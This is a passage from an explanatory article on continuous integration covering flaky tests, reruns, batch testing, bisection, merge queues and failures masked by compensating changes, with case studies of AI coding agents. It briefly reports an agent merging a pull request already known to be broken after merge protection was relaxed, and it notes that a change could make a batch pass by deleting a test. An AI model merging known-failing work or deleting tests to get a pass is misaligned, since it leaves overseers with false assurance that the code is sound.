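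| What CI does after a test fails | Sound change passes | Fault that shows half the time is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the change | 36.8% | 50% |
| Reruns the test once and accepts a pass | 99.9% | 25% |
| Reruns it up to twice and accepts any pass | 99.9999% | 12.5% |
| Reruns it ten times and accepts only ten passes | 99.0% | 49.95% |

A second rerun does almost nothing for sound changes, because the first has already removed nearly all their false failures, but it again halves the chance of catching the fault. The rule in the last row uses far more reruns and loses almost no detection. A test with a 0.1% false failure rate will probably pass ten times in a row, while a fault that shows half the time will almost certainly cause another failure. The loss of detection therefore comes from accepting any single pass. Ten reruns are practical because only about one test per sound change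 needs them.

### How much flakiness there is

In 2016, Google reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the switches from passing to failing on its main branch involved a flaky test, which made it harder to find the change that caused a real failure. A year later, Google counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky result in a single week, less than 2% of its tests. This percentage is lower because most flaky tests give no flaky results in most weeks. Larger tests were more likely to be flaky.

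Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied about 4.9 million CI runs from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Developers reran 52,610 of them, not counting runs that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. In 35,634 of the rerun cases, or 68%, at least one job both passed and failed on the same code. These flaky runs make up 0.7% of all runs, but the true share must be higher, since this method can't detect flakiness in a run that nobody repeats. Faulty changes that passed by luck are especially likely to be missing from the data, because developers have little reason to rerun a pass.

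More than 10,000 of the flaky runs needed at least two reruns before the result changed, and the maximum was 20. Allowing 20 reruns is risky. If a test detects a fault nine times out of ten, and CI accepts a change when any of the 21 runs passes, the faulty change gets through 89% of the time.

The calculation with 1,000 tests also assumed that false failures are independent, and they often aren't. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 24 Java projects whose test suites other researchers had run 10,000 times each. Of the 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, and the average group had 13.5 tests. The main causes were network problems and unstable external services.

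This grouping makes the first run more reliable but the rerun less reliable. If the 1,000 tests formed 74 groups, each failing as a whole 0.1% of the time, 93% of sound changes would pass the first run, compared with 37% if the tests failed independently. But a network problem may still be there a minute later. If half of these problems lasted through the rerun, only 96% of sound changes would pass after it, compared with 99.9% under independence. Waiting before the rerun would help more than adding a second rerun immediately.

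A single flaky test can also disrupt several projects. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) found 1,535 tests that were flaky in more than one project in OpenStack, a large set of open-source programs for running cloud services.

The cause of a test's flakiness is often hard to identify. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examines 86 flaky tests that operate a web application through a browser. The test's code and the CI log were enough to identify a cause for only 36 of them. A person or an AI agent who reads the log and dismisses a failure as "probably flaky" may therefore have little evidence.

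### Failures with a common cause

Sometimes a failure is real and repeatable, but the change under test did not cause it. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases among 77,354 failed builds in seven Apache projects by searching developers' comments for words such as "unrelated". They flagged 10,316 failures, about 13%. This is a rough count, since developers don't comment on every failure and may be wrong about some. The median time between the failure and the comment was 2.4 to 8.4 hours, depending on the project. Some of that was waiting time, but it usually still delayed the change.

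One of the best signs that a failure was unrelated to the change was an error message similar to those from other recent failures. In the results table, such failures fill a column. For example, a broken test database makes every row fail the queue tests, while a queue bug in change D makes only D's row fail them. People who submit a change usually look only at its own row, so they first look for a fault in the change.

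This happened one night in June 2026. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn describes trying to merge about a dozen pull requests to Zabriskie, a social app for live music fans. AI agents had written nearly all of the app and its tests. Of 168 CI runs, 49 failed and 10 were cancelled. The runs took 195 hours of machine time and used about $180 of a $200 budget.

The failures came mostly from the test data rather than the pull requests. The tests shared one set of invented users, concerts and songs, which the agents kept reusing even though no one was responsible for it. One test signed a shared user up for a concert, and another then failed because it expected exactly one attendee. In another case, an agent changed the rule for when two songs count as duplicates, but the script that loaded the test songs still relied on the old rule. The songs failed to load, and several pull requests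 failed for that one reason.

Rerunning these tests couldn't help, because they failed every time. Sharding used more computing power, since each run built the same faulty database on eight machines. For each failed pull request, an agent read the logs, patched the symptom it found and started CI again. Meiklejohn estimates that the agents used about two million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) debugging the same underlying problem.

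Running the failed test on the main branch would have exposed some of these causes early. If the test fails there too, the change probably didn't cause the failure. The gate should then treat the result as "not run" and wait for a repair, because a test that fails with or without the change can't show whether the change is sound. Similarly, after engineers complained about flaky tests, Meta began rerunning each failing test before its agent starts work, to confirm that it fails consistently. Meiklejohn recommends checking that the test data loads correctly before the eight shards start, so that a fault in the data causes one failure instead of dozens.

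The false failures that night also led to a false pass. One pull request was meant to speed up CI by building the test database once and copying it to every shard. It failed its own check, and Meiklejohn had already identified it as broken. But the repository's merge protection had been relaxed to clear the many stuck changes, and at 2:51 a.m. an agent merged the broken one too. Another pull request reversed it a minute later.

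## How can many changes be tested in one run, and how is the faulty one found?

Sharding and test selection shorten each run. A team can also reduce the number of runs by testing several changes together as a *batch*, like changes A, B and D in the results table. When a batch fails, the team has to find the *culprit*, the change that caused the failure.

### Pooled tests

The method comes from medicine. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to screen US Army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from several recruits and test the mixture. A negative result would clear the whole group. After a positive result, the laboratory would test each recruit separately.

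The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose a share *p* of changes is faulty and CI tests them in batches of *b*. The shared run costs each change 1/*b* of a run. All *b* changes are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*b*. Otherwise the batch fails and CI tests every change in it again, alone, which adds one run per change. The expected number of runs per change is therefore:

1/*b* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*

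With *p* = 2% and *b* = 8, this comes to 0.125 + 1 − 0.851, or 0.27, so batching saves nearly three quarters of the runs. With *p* = 20%, it comes to 0.96, because five out of six batches fail and the retests use up almost all the runs that batching saved.

| Faulty changes | Runs per change, batches of 8 | Best batch size | Runs per change at best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.27 | 8 | 0.27 |
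| 5% | 0.46 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 4 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 1.02 | 3 | 0.91 |
| 35% | 1.09 | 1 | 1.00 |

Once about 31% of changes are faulty, no batch size saves any runs with this method.

The formula assumes that faults are independent, that tests are always right and that no change repairs a fault in another. None of these assumptions holds for real code. If an agent makes the same mistake in five changes and they land in one batch, the other batches stay clean and batching works better than the formula predicts. Flaky tests make it work worse, because batches with no faulty changes fail too. If one change repairs a fault in another in the same batch, the batch passes even though it contains a faulty change.

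### Bisection

When a batch fails, CI can split it in half, test each half, and keep splitting the halves that fail, instead of retesting every change. This is called *bisection*. The table shows the steps for a batch of eight changes in which only change 6 is faulty.

| Run | Changes tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | fail |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | pass |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | fail |
| 4 | 5 and 6 | fail |
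| 5 | 7 and 8 | pass |
| 6 | 5 | pass |
| 7 | 6 | fail |

Bisecting the failed batch takes seven runs, only one fewer than testing the eight changes individually. Most of the benefit of batching comes from batches that pass. In general, finding one culprit in a batch of *n* changes takes 2 × log₂(*n*) + 1 runs, according to *Bisecting Commits and Modeling Commit Risk during Testing* (Najafi, Rigby and Shang, 2019). The factor of two is there because CI tests both halves each time. If there were certain to be only one culprit, CI could test one half and infer the result of the other, and four runs would be enough. But the other half may contain a second culprit. With one culprit in each half of the batch of eight, bisection takes 11 runs, three more than testing every change individually.

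If a pair of changes fails and the first passes alone, CI can skip testing the second, which must be faulty as long as the tests are reliable and the two changes don't conflict. If each change independently has a probability *p* of being faulty, a pair then takes 1 + [1 − (1 − *p*)²] + *p* runs on average. That is fewer than the two runs needed to test the changes separately as long as *p* is below about 38%. Without the skipped run, pairs save runs only when *p* is below about 29%.

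### Measured savings

Najafi and his co-authors simulated batches of 1 to 20 changes using nine months of test records from three projects at Ericsson, the mobile network equipment maker. In the project with the fewest culprits (2.8% of changes), batches of nine worked best and saved 72% of test runs. In a project where 6.8% of changes were culprits, batches of four saved 46%.

Flaky tests reduced these savings. Between 17% and 24% of the projects' batches failed although no change in them was at fault, and each of these failures set off a useless bisection. A larger batch gives flaky tests more chances to cause such a failure. When the simulation included these failures, the best batch size in the first project fell from nine to four and the saving fell from 72% to about 41%.

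Najafi and colleagues also tried to guess which change in a failed batch was faulty. Their method scores each change by how often the failing test has failed in the past when someone edited the same files. CI then tests the highest-scoring changes alone and the rest together. For a batch of four, this takes three runs instead of five if the guess is right. The method needed up to 9% fewer runs than ordinary bisection.

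*Software Batch Testing to Reduce Build Test Executions* (Beheshtian, 2020) compared five methods on the records of nine open-source projects and found that the guesses did not help.

| Method | Average saving in runs |
|---|---|
| Bisect every failed batch | 46% |
| Use batches of four and test each change alone after a failure | 48% |
| Bisect larger batches down to four, then test each change alone | 50% |
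| After a failure, test the riskiest changes alone and the rest together | 44% |
| Add changes to a batch until its predicted risk reaches a limit | 49% |

Batches of four work well, and a team can skip bisection with them and lose very little, because finding one faulty change takes four more runs whether the team bisects the batch or tests each change separately. Larger batches save little more. On average, batches of two achieved 72% of the possible saving, and batches of four achieved 93%.

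These averages don't include how long it takes to find a faulty change. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) argues that a fixed batch size can place a risky change in a large batch, so it takes longer to discover that the change made the software slower.

Earlier simulations also assumed, in effect, that one machine ran everything and that CI reran the whole test suite after each failure. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby, 2023) drops both assumptions. In its example, testing eight changes separately would take 24 test runs, but only six different tests are involved. CI runs those six once on the whole batch. One test fails, so CI reruns only that test, once on each half of the batch and then on four single changes. The total is 12 test runs instead of 24.

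They then simulated parallel batching with test records from Ericsson and Chrome. Batches of four matched the actual average wait for results with up to 72% fewer machines. Testing the whole queue as one batch, whatever its size, matched it with up to 91% fewer. The simulation counted a test as failing on a batch only if it had failed on one of the changes alone, so it left out failures that appear only when changes are combined.

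The same study, citing later work by Beheshtian's group, reports that batching with bisection shortens the wait when the failure rate is below 40%. That figure is close to the 38% limit for pairs, although it comes from real projects, where failures are not independent.

In *The Energy Impact of Batch Testing in Continuous Integration*, Oszkó, Liu and colleagues (2026) actually ran the tests for 160 commits (saved versions of the code) from each of eight open-source Java projects and measured processor energy use. Batches of eight, with bisection down to four, saved 57% to 88% of the energy. A method that adjusts the batch size to recent failures saved 59% to 94%. Most of the variation between projects came from their failure rates. Projects with no failures saved about 87% with batches of eight, almost exactly the 7/8 expected when one test run replaces eight.

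Batching saved 57% in a project where 36% of commits failed, although Dorfman's formula predicts no saving at that failure rate. This may be partly because failures on a main branch come in streaks, since the branch stays broken until someone repairs it. The experiment also tested only the newest commit in each batch, so it could miss a fault that a later commit had already repaired. Oszkó and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates the savings. Changes that arrive separately from different agents would be less likely to repair each other's faults.

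### Merge queues

Testing each change separately also misses conflicts with changes merged since its author copied the main branch. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) says this is why large organisations test each change in the form that will be merged.

A *merge queue* puts approved changes in order and tests each one on top of those ahead of it. Suppose five changes are waiting. Testing them one after another would take five times as long as a single run, so the queue starts five runs at once. The first run tests change 1, the second tests changes 1 and 2 together, and so on up to all five. These runs are *speculative* because the queue starts them on the assumption that every change ahead will pass. If every run passes, all five changes merge in the time of one run.

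Now suppose change 2 is faulty. The run with change 1 passes and the run with changes 1 and 2 fails, so the queue can identify change 2 as faulty without bisecting. It merges change 1 and removes change 2. But the runs for changes 3, 4 and 5 all included change 2, so the queue has to repeat them without it, and merging the four good changes takes eight runs in total.

A longer queue wastes more runs. If the queue tests 20 changes at a time and restarts from the first failure, each round merges or removes (1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰)/*p* changes on average. With *p* = 2%, that is 16.6 changes, or 1.2 runs per change. With *p* = 20%, it is 4.9 changes, or about four runs per change. A queue can avoid some of this waste by cancelling the runs behind a failure early.

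False failures also count towards *p*. tianpan.co's *The merge queue is the new bottleneck* (2026) calls this restart the most expensive event in running a merge queue and argues that its frequency depends more on flaky tests than on bad code.

Uber's SubmitQueue, which the company first described in 2019, prepares for failures by running speculative builds. While testing changes 1, 2 and 3 together, a system like this can also test 1 and 3 without 2, so that a result for change 3 is ready if change 2 fails. Running every combination is impractical, because the tenth change in a queue has 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of changes ahead of it, so SubmitQueue has to choose which builds to run first. *CI at Scale* (2025) reports that small changes can wait a long time behind large ones when this prioritization ranks their speculative builds low.

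Many queues combine speculation with batching. GitHub used to group up to 15 pull requests into a "train" run by an engineer, and a developer could wait more than eight hours and then have the change removed because of a conflict. Its merge queue now forms the groups automatically, removes pull requests that conflict and regroups the rest. It can deploy 30 or more changes together, and the average wait has fallen by a third. Bernstein's *Merge queue*, the documentation of one software project, describes a rule that a group merges only if everything in it passes. Some queues have looser settings that let a failed change merge with its group.

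### Google's machine-generated changes

Google sometimes has to make the same edit in hundreds of thousands of places, for example to replace an outdated function. *Large-Scale Changes*, Wright's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, explains how the company tests such an edit. A tool called Rosie first divides it along project and ownership boundaries into many small changes, each of which must be safe to merge without the others.

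Most of them affect fewer than a thousand of Google's millions of tests, and CI runs those tests for each change separately. The changes that affect more go through a batch process:

1. CI applies the changes together and runs every test that any of them affects, once.
2. For each change, CI reruns only the tests that the change affects and that failed in the joint run.

Suppose 100 changes each affect 50,000 tests, and together they affect 200,000 different tests. Testing the changes separately would take 5 million test runs. Testing them jointly takes 200,000, and if 40 tests fail, the second step adds at most 40 × 100, or 4,000, for a total of at most 204,000. Adding another change to the batch adds few test runs, because the joint run usually covers almost every test already.

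Rosie ignores recently flaky tests to limit false failures. Google trusts these mechanical edits, which should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, more than a test with a record of false failures. If one such edit in 10,000 breaks a given test, and the test fails falsely 1% of the time, only about one failure in a hundred is real. Google accepts that it may miss faults that only a flaky test can detect, and reports that this happens very rarely.

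This rule may not suit changes that agents write freely. An agent's repair to a message queue is meant to alter the program's behaviour, so it is much more likely to be faulty, and a failure from the same test is much stronger evidence against it. For concurrency bugs like the one in Effect, the flaky test may be the only one that can detect the fault.

### Finding a culprit with unreliable tests

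Some faults are found only after a change has merged. Google runs tests at intervals instead of running every test on every change, so when a test fails, any change since its last pass could be the cause. Bisection can search this range too, and because the changes merged in a known order, it needs to test only one version at each step. But if a test wrongly fails on a version without the fault, the search continues in the wrong half and identifies a sound change as the cause.

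*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) presents the method that Google uses instead. The method gives each suspect a probability of being the culprit and reserves some probability for there being no culprit because the original failure was false. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. After each run, the method updates them with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each probability by how likely the observed result would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

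The method assumes that a broken test can't pass, so a pass clears the newest change in the tested version and every change before it. A failure might be false. If the test's false failure rate is *f*, then after a failure the method multiplies by *f* the probability that each change later than the tested version is the culprit, and the probability that there is no culprit.

Take four suspects, equal starting probabilities and *f* = 10%:

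| Result | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any run | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fails with changes 1 and 2 applied | 43% | 43% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Passes with only change 1 applied | 0% | 77% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Fails again with changes 1 and 2 applied | 0% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Plain bisection would stop after the second run and identify change 2 as the faulty one, with a 23% chance of being wrong. The Bayesian method runs the test once more. It adds up the probabilities from the oldest suspect onwards and picks a version to test near the point where the total reaches 50%.

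Google starts with a higher probability for changes to files that are close to the test in the dependency graph, and bases the starting probability of "no culprit" on how often past failures were false. Before searching further, it therefore tends to rerun a test with a flaky history on the version where it failed.

The evaluation used 13,600 test failures, about 60% of which were caused by a code change. For those failures, the full Bayesian method identified the right change about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain bisection, which means about a third fewer errors. Its advantage was much larger when no code change had caused the failure. Rerunning tests up to eight times at each step made bisection more accurate overall, but it was still less accurate than the Bayesian method and used more runs.

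The comparison may somewhat favour the new method. The cases came from conclusions that Google's production system had reached using the same algorithm, so cases that confuse the algorithm may be underrepresented. A separate program then checked those conclusions with many reruns.

Other teams have found that a good initial estimate of which changes are likely to be faulty also saves runs. In the three large systems in *BISCEPTER* (2026), half of all bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of commits. Searching recent commits first cut the number of steps by about 26% on average. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) tested a weighted search on 23 failed batches from SAP's HANA database. The weighted search needed fewer steps than ordinary bisection in 18 cases and more in three.

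### Batch sizes for AI-written changes

The right batch size depends on how often changes fail, and the published rates for AI agents vary a lot. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that about 75% of 99,930 CI runs on agents' pull requests succeeded, ranging from 64% for OpenAI's Codex to over 81% for Devin. Shah and colleagues used the same public collection of pull requests and found success rates of 77% for Devin and 93% for GitHub's Copilot. Ghaleb's rate for Copilot was only 69% to 75%. Different selection rules probably explain much of the gap. Shah's team counted only runs that an agent had set off and left out cancelled runs, which Ghaleb included.

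Both studies mostly cover agents from 2025, so current agents may do better. Failing about a quarter of the time also isn't unique to agents. CircleCI (2026) reports that 76.7% of all runs on its customers' main branches succeeded in the second quarter of 2026, counting code from any author.

The best model in *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) repaired only 18.9% of 567 failed CI runs. The other 81% can't serve as a failure rate for ordinary changes because the task was harder. Each attempt started from code that was already failing, often because of its environment or settings.

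If a quarter of new changes fail, the formula gives a batch size of three and a saving of 9%. That hardly justifies the extra delay and complexity, so it is better to test each new change alone. The failure rate used to choose the batch size should include false failures, because they force the same retests as real ones.

Changes that have already passed alone fail much less often in a merge queue. *State of Merge Queues 2026* (Danjou, 2026) analysed about 153,000 merges by customers of Mergify, a merge queue company that Danjou co-founded. Of the changes with a visible sign of AI assistance, 1.9% had been in a batch that failed, compared with 4.4% of the others. This doesn't show that AI writes safer code, because the figures include sound changes that shared a batch with a faulty one, and teams that label AI assistance may be more careful in general. Only a few hundred of the merges came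 from agents working on their own. The data also exclude changes that the queue removed and that never merged.

For a rough failure rate of 2% to 5%, the formula gives a batch size of five to eight changes for this second test. Each change then needs about 1.3 to 1.4 runs in total instead of two, including the one it passed alone. Few teams batch changes this way. In Danjou's data, 94% of merges to private repositories went through the queue one at a time.

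*How we made our merge queue lower its own quality bar* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Mergify cautiously introduced batching in its own queue. The queue can run five tests at once, and it tested every change separately until agents began submitting changes in bursts. It now sets the batch size by dividing the number of waiting changes by the number of free test slots and rounding up, with a limit of two changes per batch. On a busy day in June 2026, 74% of its runs tested two changes, and two days later none did. Merges per day did not rise, because the queue already had enough capacity on most days. The limit is low because a fault that the tests miss is harder to undo when another change has merged on top of it.

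The programmer Steve Yegge's alternative to a merge queue goes to the other extreme by merging agents' work in large batches. Danjou criticises this approach in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, using the example of a batch of 150 commits. Even if each commit had only a 2% chance of being faulty, the batch would contain three faults on average and pass just 5% of the time. Danjou's main objection is that by the time a test fails, the agents have finished and nobody can connect the failure to what one of them was trying to do. Bisection could still find the faulty commits if CI kept them separate, but whoever repairs them would also need a record of each agent's task.

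## How can a passing group hide a failing change?

A passing batch can contain a change that would have failed alone. This is one form of *masking*, in which one change or result hides the failure of another. It can happen even when every test gives the right result for the code it runs on. CI looks for the change responsible only when a batch fails, so a masked change merges with the rest of its batch.

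### Changes that make up for each other

Suppose change A makes a message queue deliver some messages twice, and change B makes the receiver discard any message it has already seen. A test sends one message and counts how many times the receiver processes it.

| Code tested | Message test |
|---|---|
| Main branch | pass |
| Main branch + A | fail |
| Main branch + B | pass |
| Main branch + A + B | pass |

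If CI tests only the last combination, both changes merge. The test passes on the new main branch only because B compensates for A. Any receiver without B's filter may still process messages twice. B could also have made the batch pass by deleting the test, leaving the fault in place with nothing to detect it.

The fault shows up when someone separates the two changes. If a developer reverts B because it slows the receiver down, the message test fails. The revert looks like the cause, although A introduced the fault, perhaps weeks earlier.

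Bisection can also identify the wrong change. Suppose a later change breaks the message test again, and the last version known to pass is older than A. If the search tests a version that contains A but not B, that version fails. The search then moves to older changes and ends at A, whose fault B had already hidden, without reaching the change that caused the new failure.

Pooled tests and bisection both assume that if a set of changes fails a test, every larger set containing it also fails. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) calls this property *monotony*. When it holds, a passing batch clears every change in it, because a single bad change would have made the whole batch fail. Zeller pointed out that "undoing" changes such as B, which make a failing program pass again, break this rule.

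### Queue settings that admit failed changes

Some merge queues let a change merge even if its own run failed. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes a setting named "Only merge non-failing pull requests". If a team turns it off, pull requests that failed required checks can join a group as long as the last pull request in the group passed. Each run in the queue includes all the changes ahead of it, so the last run tests the whole group.

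Mergify announced a similar option, `skip_intermediate_results`, in *Skip Intermediate Results* (2025). The option is off by default. In *Anti-flake protection*, Trunk, which also sells a merge queue, gives an example with three changes. The second change fails, but the queue holds it in place while testing the third change on top of it. The third run passes, and all three changes merge.

The vendors offer these settings as protection against flaky tests. If a failure disappears in a later run that contains the same change, they reason, it was probably false. In the June 2026 version of Mergify's *Merge Queue Batches*, the company called the option safe because "a real bug would also fail the larger batch". That is monotony again, and compensation breaks it. The queue sees the same results in both cases:

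| Run | A is sound, but a test failed by chance | A is faulty, and B compensates |
|---|---|---|
| A | fail | fail |
| A + B | pass | pass |

How much this matters depends on how often changes compensate for each other. Suppose a team tests 10,000 changes, of which 180 contain a fault that always fails a test, 20 contain a timing fault that a test detects half the time, and 9,800 are sound. If 5% of the sound changes fail by chance and the later runs have no false failures, the queue still merges those 490 sound changes. It also merges 5 changes with timing faults, which fail once and then pass. If 1% of the other 180 faulty changes have a compensating change behind them, about 2 of those merge too. Of the 497 failed changes that merge, 7 are faulty, or 1.4%.

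The vendors' reasoning therefore works well when compensating changes are rare. But agents often work on top of one another's code and patch whatever they find broken. If 20% of those 180 changes have a compensating change behind them, 41 of the 531 admitted changes are faulty, or nearly 8%.

Rerunning A without B would distinguish the two cases in the table. A chance failure would probably disappear, while a fault in A would make the test fail again. With the figures above, this would take about 680 extra runs per 10,000 changes. Rerunning would still let through some timing faults, as does any rule that accepts one pass after a failure.

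Trunk says its protection removes 80–90% of the blocks that flaky tests cause, typically for 10–20% more CI cost. It also warns that the feature can mask underlying problems, and advises teams to leave it off if less than 2% of their runs are flaky. Mergify recommended turning its option off when a team needs every intermediate version validated for compliance. Mergify's *Merge Queue Batches* now also requires that the later runs together have tested every scope, or named part of the code base, that the failed change touches. This prevents a change from merging on the basis of a run that skipped its tests, but it doesn't prevent compensation.

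Ordinary batching has the same weakness, even without a special setting. Mergify's *Performance* acknowledges that "hidden failures inside a passing batch can land on main", and presents this as the tradeoff for getting both speed and low cost.

### Changes that work alone and fail together

The opposite problem is a group that fails although every change in it passes alone. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a service that stores prices in a database. Change A adds a cache, a temporary copy of prices the program has already looked up, and clears a cached price whenever the existing update function changes it. Change B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Once both merge, a bulk update can lower a price from 100 to 80 in the database while customers still see the cached 100. The two edits don't overlap, so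 the version control system combines them without reporting a conflict.

Two changes can also depend on each other. If one renames a function and the other updates every file that calls it, the program works with both changes but breaks with only one.

| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B compensates for A | fail | pass | pass |
| A and B conflict | pass | pass | fail |
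| A and B need each other | fail | fail | pass |

The pooled-testing formula assumes that none of these rows occurs. In *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments*, D'yachkov, Macula and colleagues (2001) study pooled tests without that assumption. They describe "complexes", sets of items that give a positive result only when the whole set is in the pool, and "inhibitors", which make a pool negative even if it contains a defective item. Conflicting changes form a complex. A compensating change acts as a weaker inhibitor, since it usually hides only certain faults in certain tests.

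Nobody knows how common conflicts are among changes that agents write in parallel. Xia and his co-authors tried to measure this using pairs of real pull requests to Django, a Python library for building websites. An AI agent did the two tasks in each pair separately, starting from the same version of the code, and the researchers merged the results. They counted a test as evidence of a conflict only if it passed with each change alone and failed with the two combined.

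The researchers' first conflict counts were much too high. They had run only each change's own tests when checking it alone, but both changes' tests on the merged code. If change B alone broke one of change A's tests, the failure first appeared in the merged run and looked like a conflict. When the researchers ran the same tests every time and discarded the agents' edits to test files, only one of 834 runs on 417 pairs showed a conflict.

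Conflicts were easy to produce deliberately. When one change altered a Django function and an agent, unaware of this, wrote code that used the function, the merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent was given a short, accurate description of the other change, the merged code worked in 89 of 108 runs.

Neither figure is an estimate for everyday work, because the real pull requests had all been through human review, which may have removed conflicts, and the researchers designed the other tasks to conflict. The rate for unreviewed changes from parallel agents could be anywhere between the two.

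*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests overlapped in time with others, which gives them many chances to conflict. When the researchers merged 747 pairs, 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents had edits that the version control system could not combine. Version control detects those conflicts, but the study did not measure how many of the pairs that merged cleanly still conflicted by failing to build or behaving wrongly. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) reports that tests missed a significant share of such conflicts.

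Finding a conflicting pair takes a different search from finding one faulty change. If CI splits a failed batch in half and both halves pass, ordinary bisection has nowhere to go. Zeller's method, *delta debugging*, then searches one half while keeping the other half applied. His example has eight changes, of which 3 and 6 fail only together:

| Run | Changes applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | pass |
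| 2 | 5 to 8 | pass |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | pass |
| 4 | 3 to 8 | fail |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | fail, so change 3 is part of the cause |
| 6 | 1 to 6 | fail |
| 7 | 1 to 5 | pass, so change 6 is the other part |

A merge queue can keep the main branch working without this search. It merges change 3, finds that change 6 fails on top of it, and removes 6. The queue then records 6 as the faulty change, although it may be no more at fault than 3.

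Three or more changes can also fail together even if every pair of them works. The 206 pull requests that Effect received in three days contain about 1.4 million possible groups of three.

### One failure in front of another

A failing run can hide faults too. If CI stops at the first failure and a change breaks three tests, the failures show up one run at a time.

| Round | Queue test | Cache test | Search test |
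|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | not run | not run |
| 2 | pass | fail | not run |
| 3 | pass | pass | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass |

A single test failure in a batch can hide faults in more than one change. If changes D and F both break the queue test, the batch shows a single failure. A search that stops after finding D leaves F undetected, so CI has to test the rest of the batch again before merging it.

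Stopping a test run early makes sense when the goal is to find the cause of a known failure. Mergify's *Changelog* describes a 2026 feature for this. When a batch fails, the queue splits it and tests each part, starting with the tests that failed before. If one of them fails again, the run for that part stops. This finds the faulty change sooner, but leaves that part with no results for the remaining tests.

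Too many failures can hide a failing change, just as too few results can. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) studied the CI system of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Each build had 250 flaky tests on average, while a build with a real fault had one test that revealed it. Existing tools for detecting flaky tests wrongly classified 76.2% of the real failures as flaky.

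Ignoring tests with a history of flakiness would have been even riskier. In three quarters of the failing builds, every test that revealed the fault had been flaky in some other build. A gate that ignored all such tests would have passed those builds.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

A single result that hides several faults can also stop a whole team of agents from making progress. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions that a computer can run. The goal was to compile the Linux operating system kernel, whose correct behaviour depends on a huge amount of C code.

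Each agent worked in its own container with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. An agent that finished a task merged the others' changes into its copy, submitted its work and started a new session. No agent directed the others. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

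This worked well while there were many failing tests, since each agent could choose a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent moved on to compiling a different small open-source project. They then tried to compile the Linux kernel, which gave only a single pass or fail result. Every agent ran into the same bug, wrote its own fix and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

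Carlini split the kernel build between two compilers, using GCC, an established C compiler, as a trusted reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the program could switch some of them back to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. Each agent had a different selection of files, so the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time.

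An invented case shows why small selections help. Suppose Claude's compiler mistranslates ten of the kernel's files, and any one of them breaks the kernel. A kernel compiled entirely with it always fails. If each agent compiles a random 10% of the files with it, about 35% of the kernels work. Of the kernels that fail, about 60% contain only one of the bad files. When two agents each have one bad file, the files differ 90% of the time.

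Some bugs remained after this search. Certain pairs of files worked when Claude's compiler compiled either one alone, but failed when it compiled both. A selection of 10% of the files includes both members of a given pair only about 1% of the time, so small selections rarely reveal these bugs. A selection of half the files would include the pair 25% of the time, but selections that large are useful only after the agents have fixed most of the single-file bugs, because until then nearly every kernel would fail. Even when a selection includes the pair, switching either file back to GCC makes the kernel work, so neither file looks faulty alone. Carlini used delta debugging to find these pairs.

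The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, although on x86 it still relied on GCC for a small part needed at startup. People also did more of the work than you might expect from the number of agents. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who noted that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the kernel bug. GCC was also an unusually good reference, because most new software has no existing program that does the same job correctly, file by file.

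### The same pass rate with different failures

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, until Carlini introduced CI with stricter rules. A pass rate can easily hide these breakages, because newly fixed tests offset newly broken ones.

Suppose a team has 10,000 changes waiting, upgrades its database software and checks them all again. The pass rate is 99% both before and after the upgrade.

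| | Passes after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 9,800 | 100 |
| Failed before | 100 | 0 |

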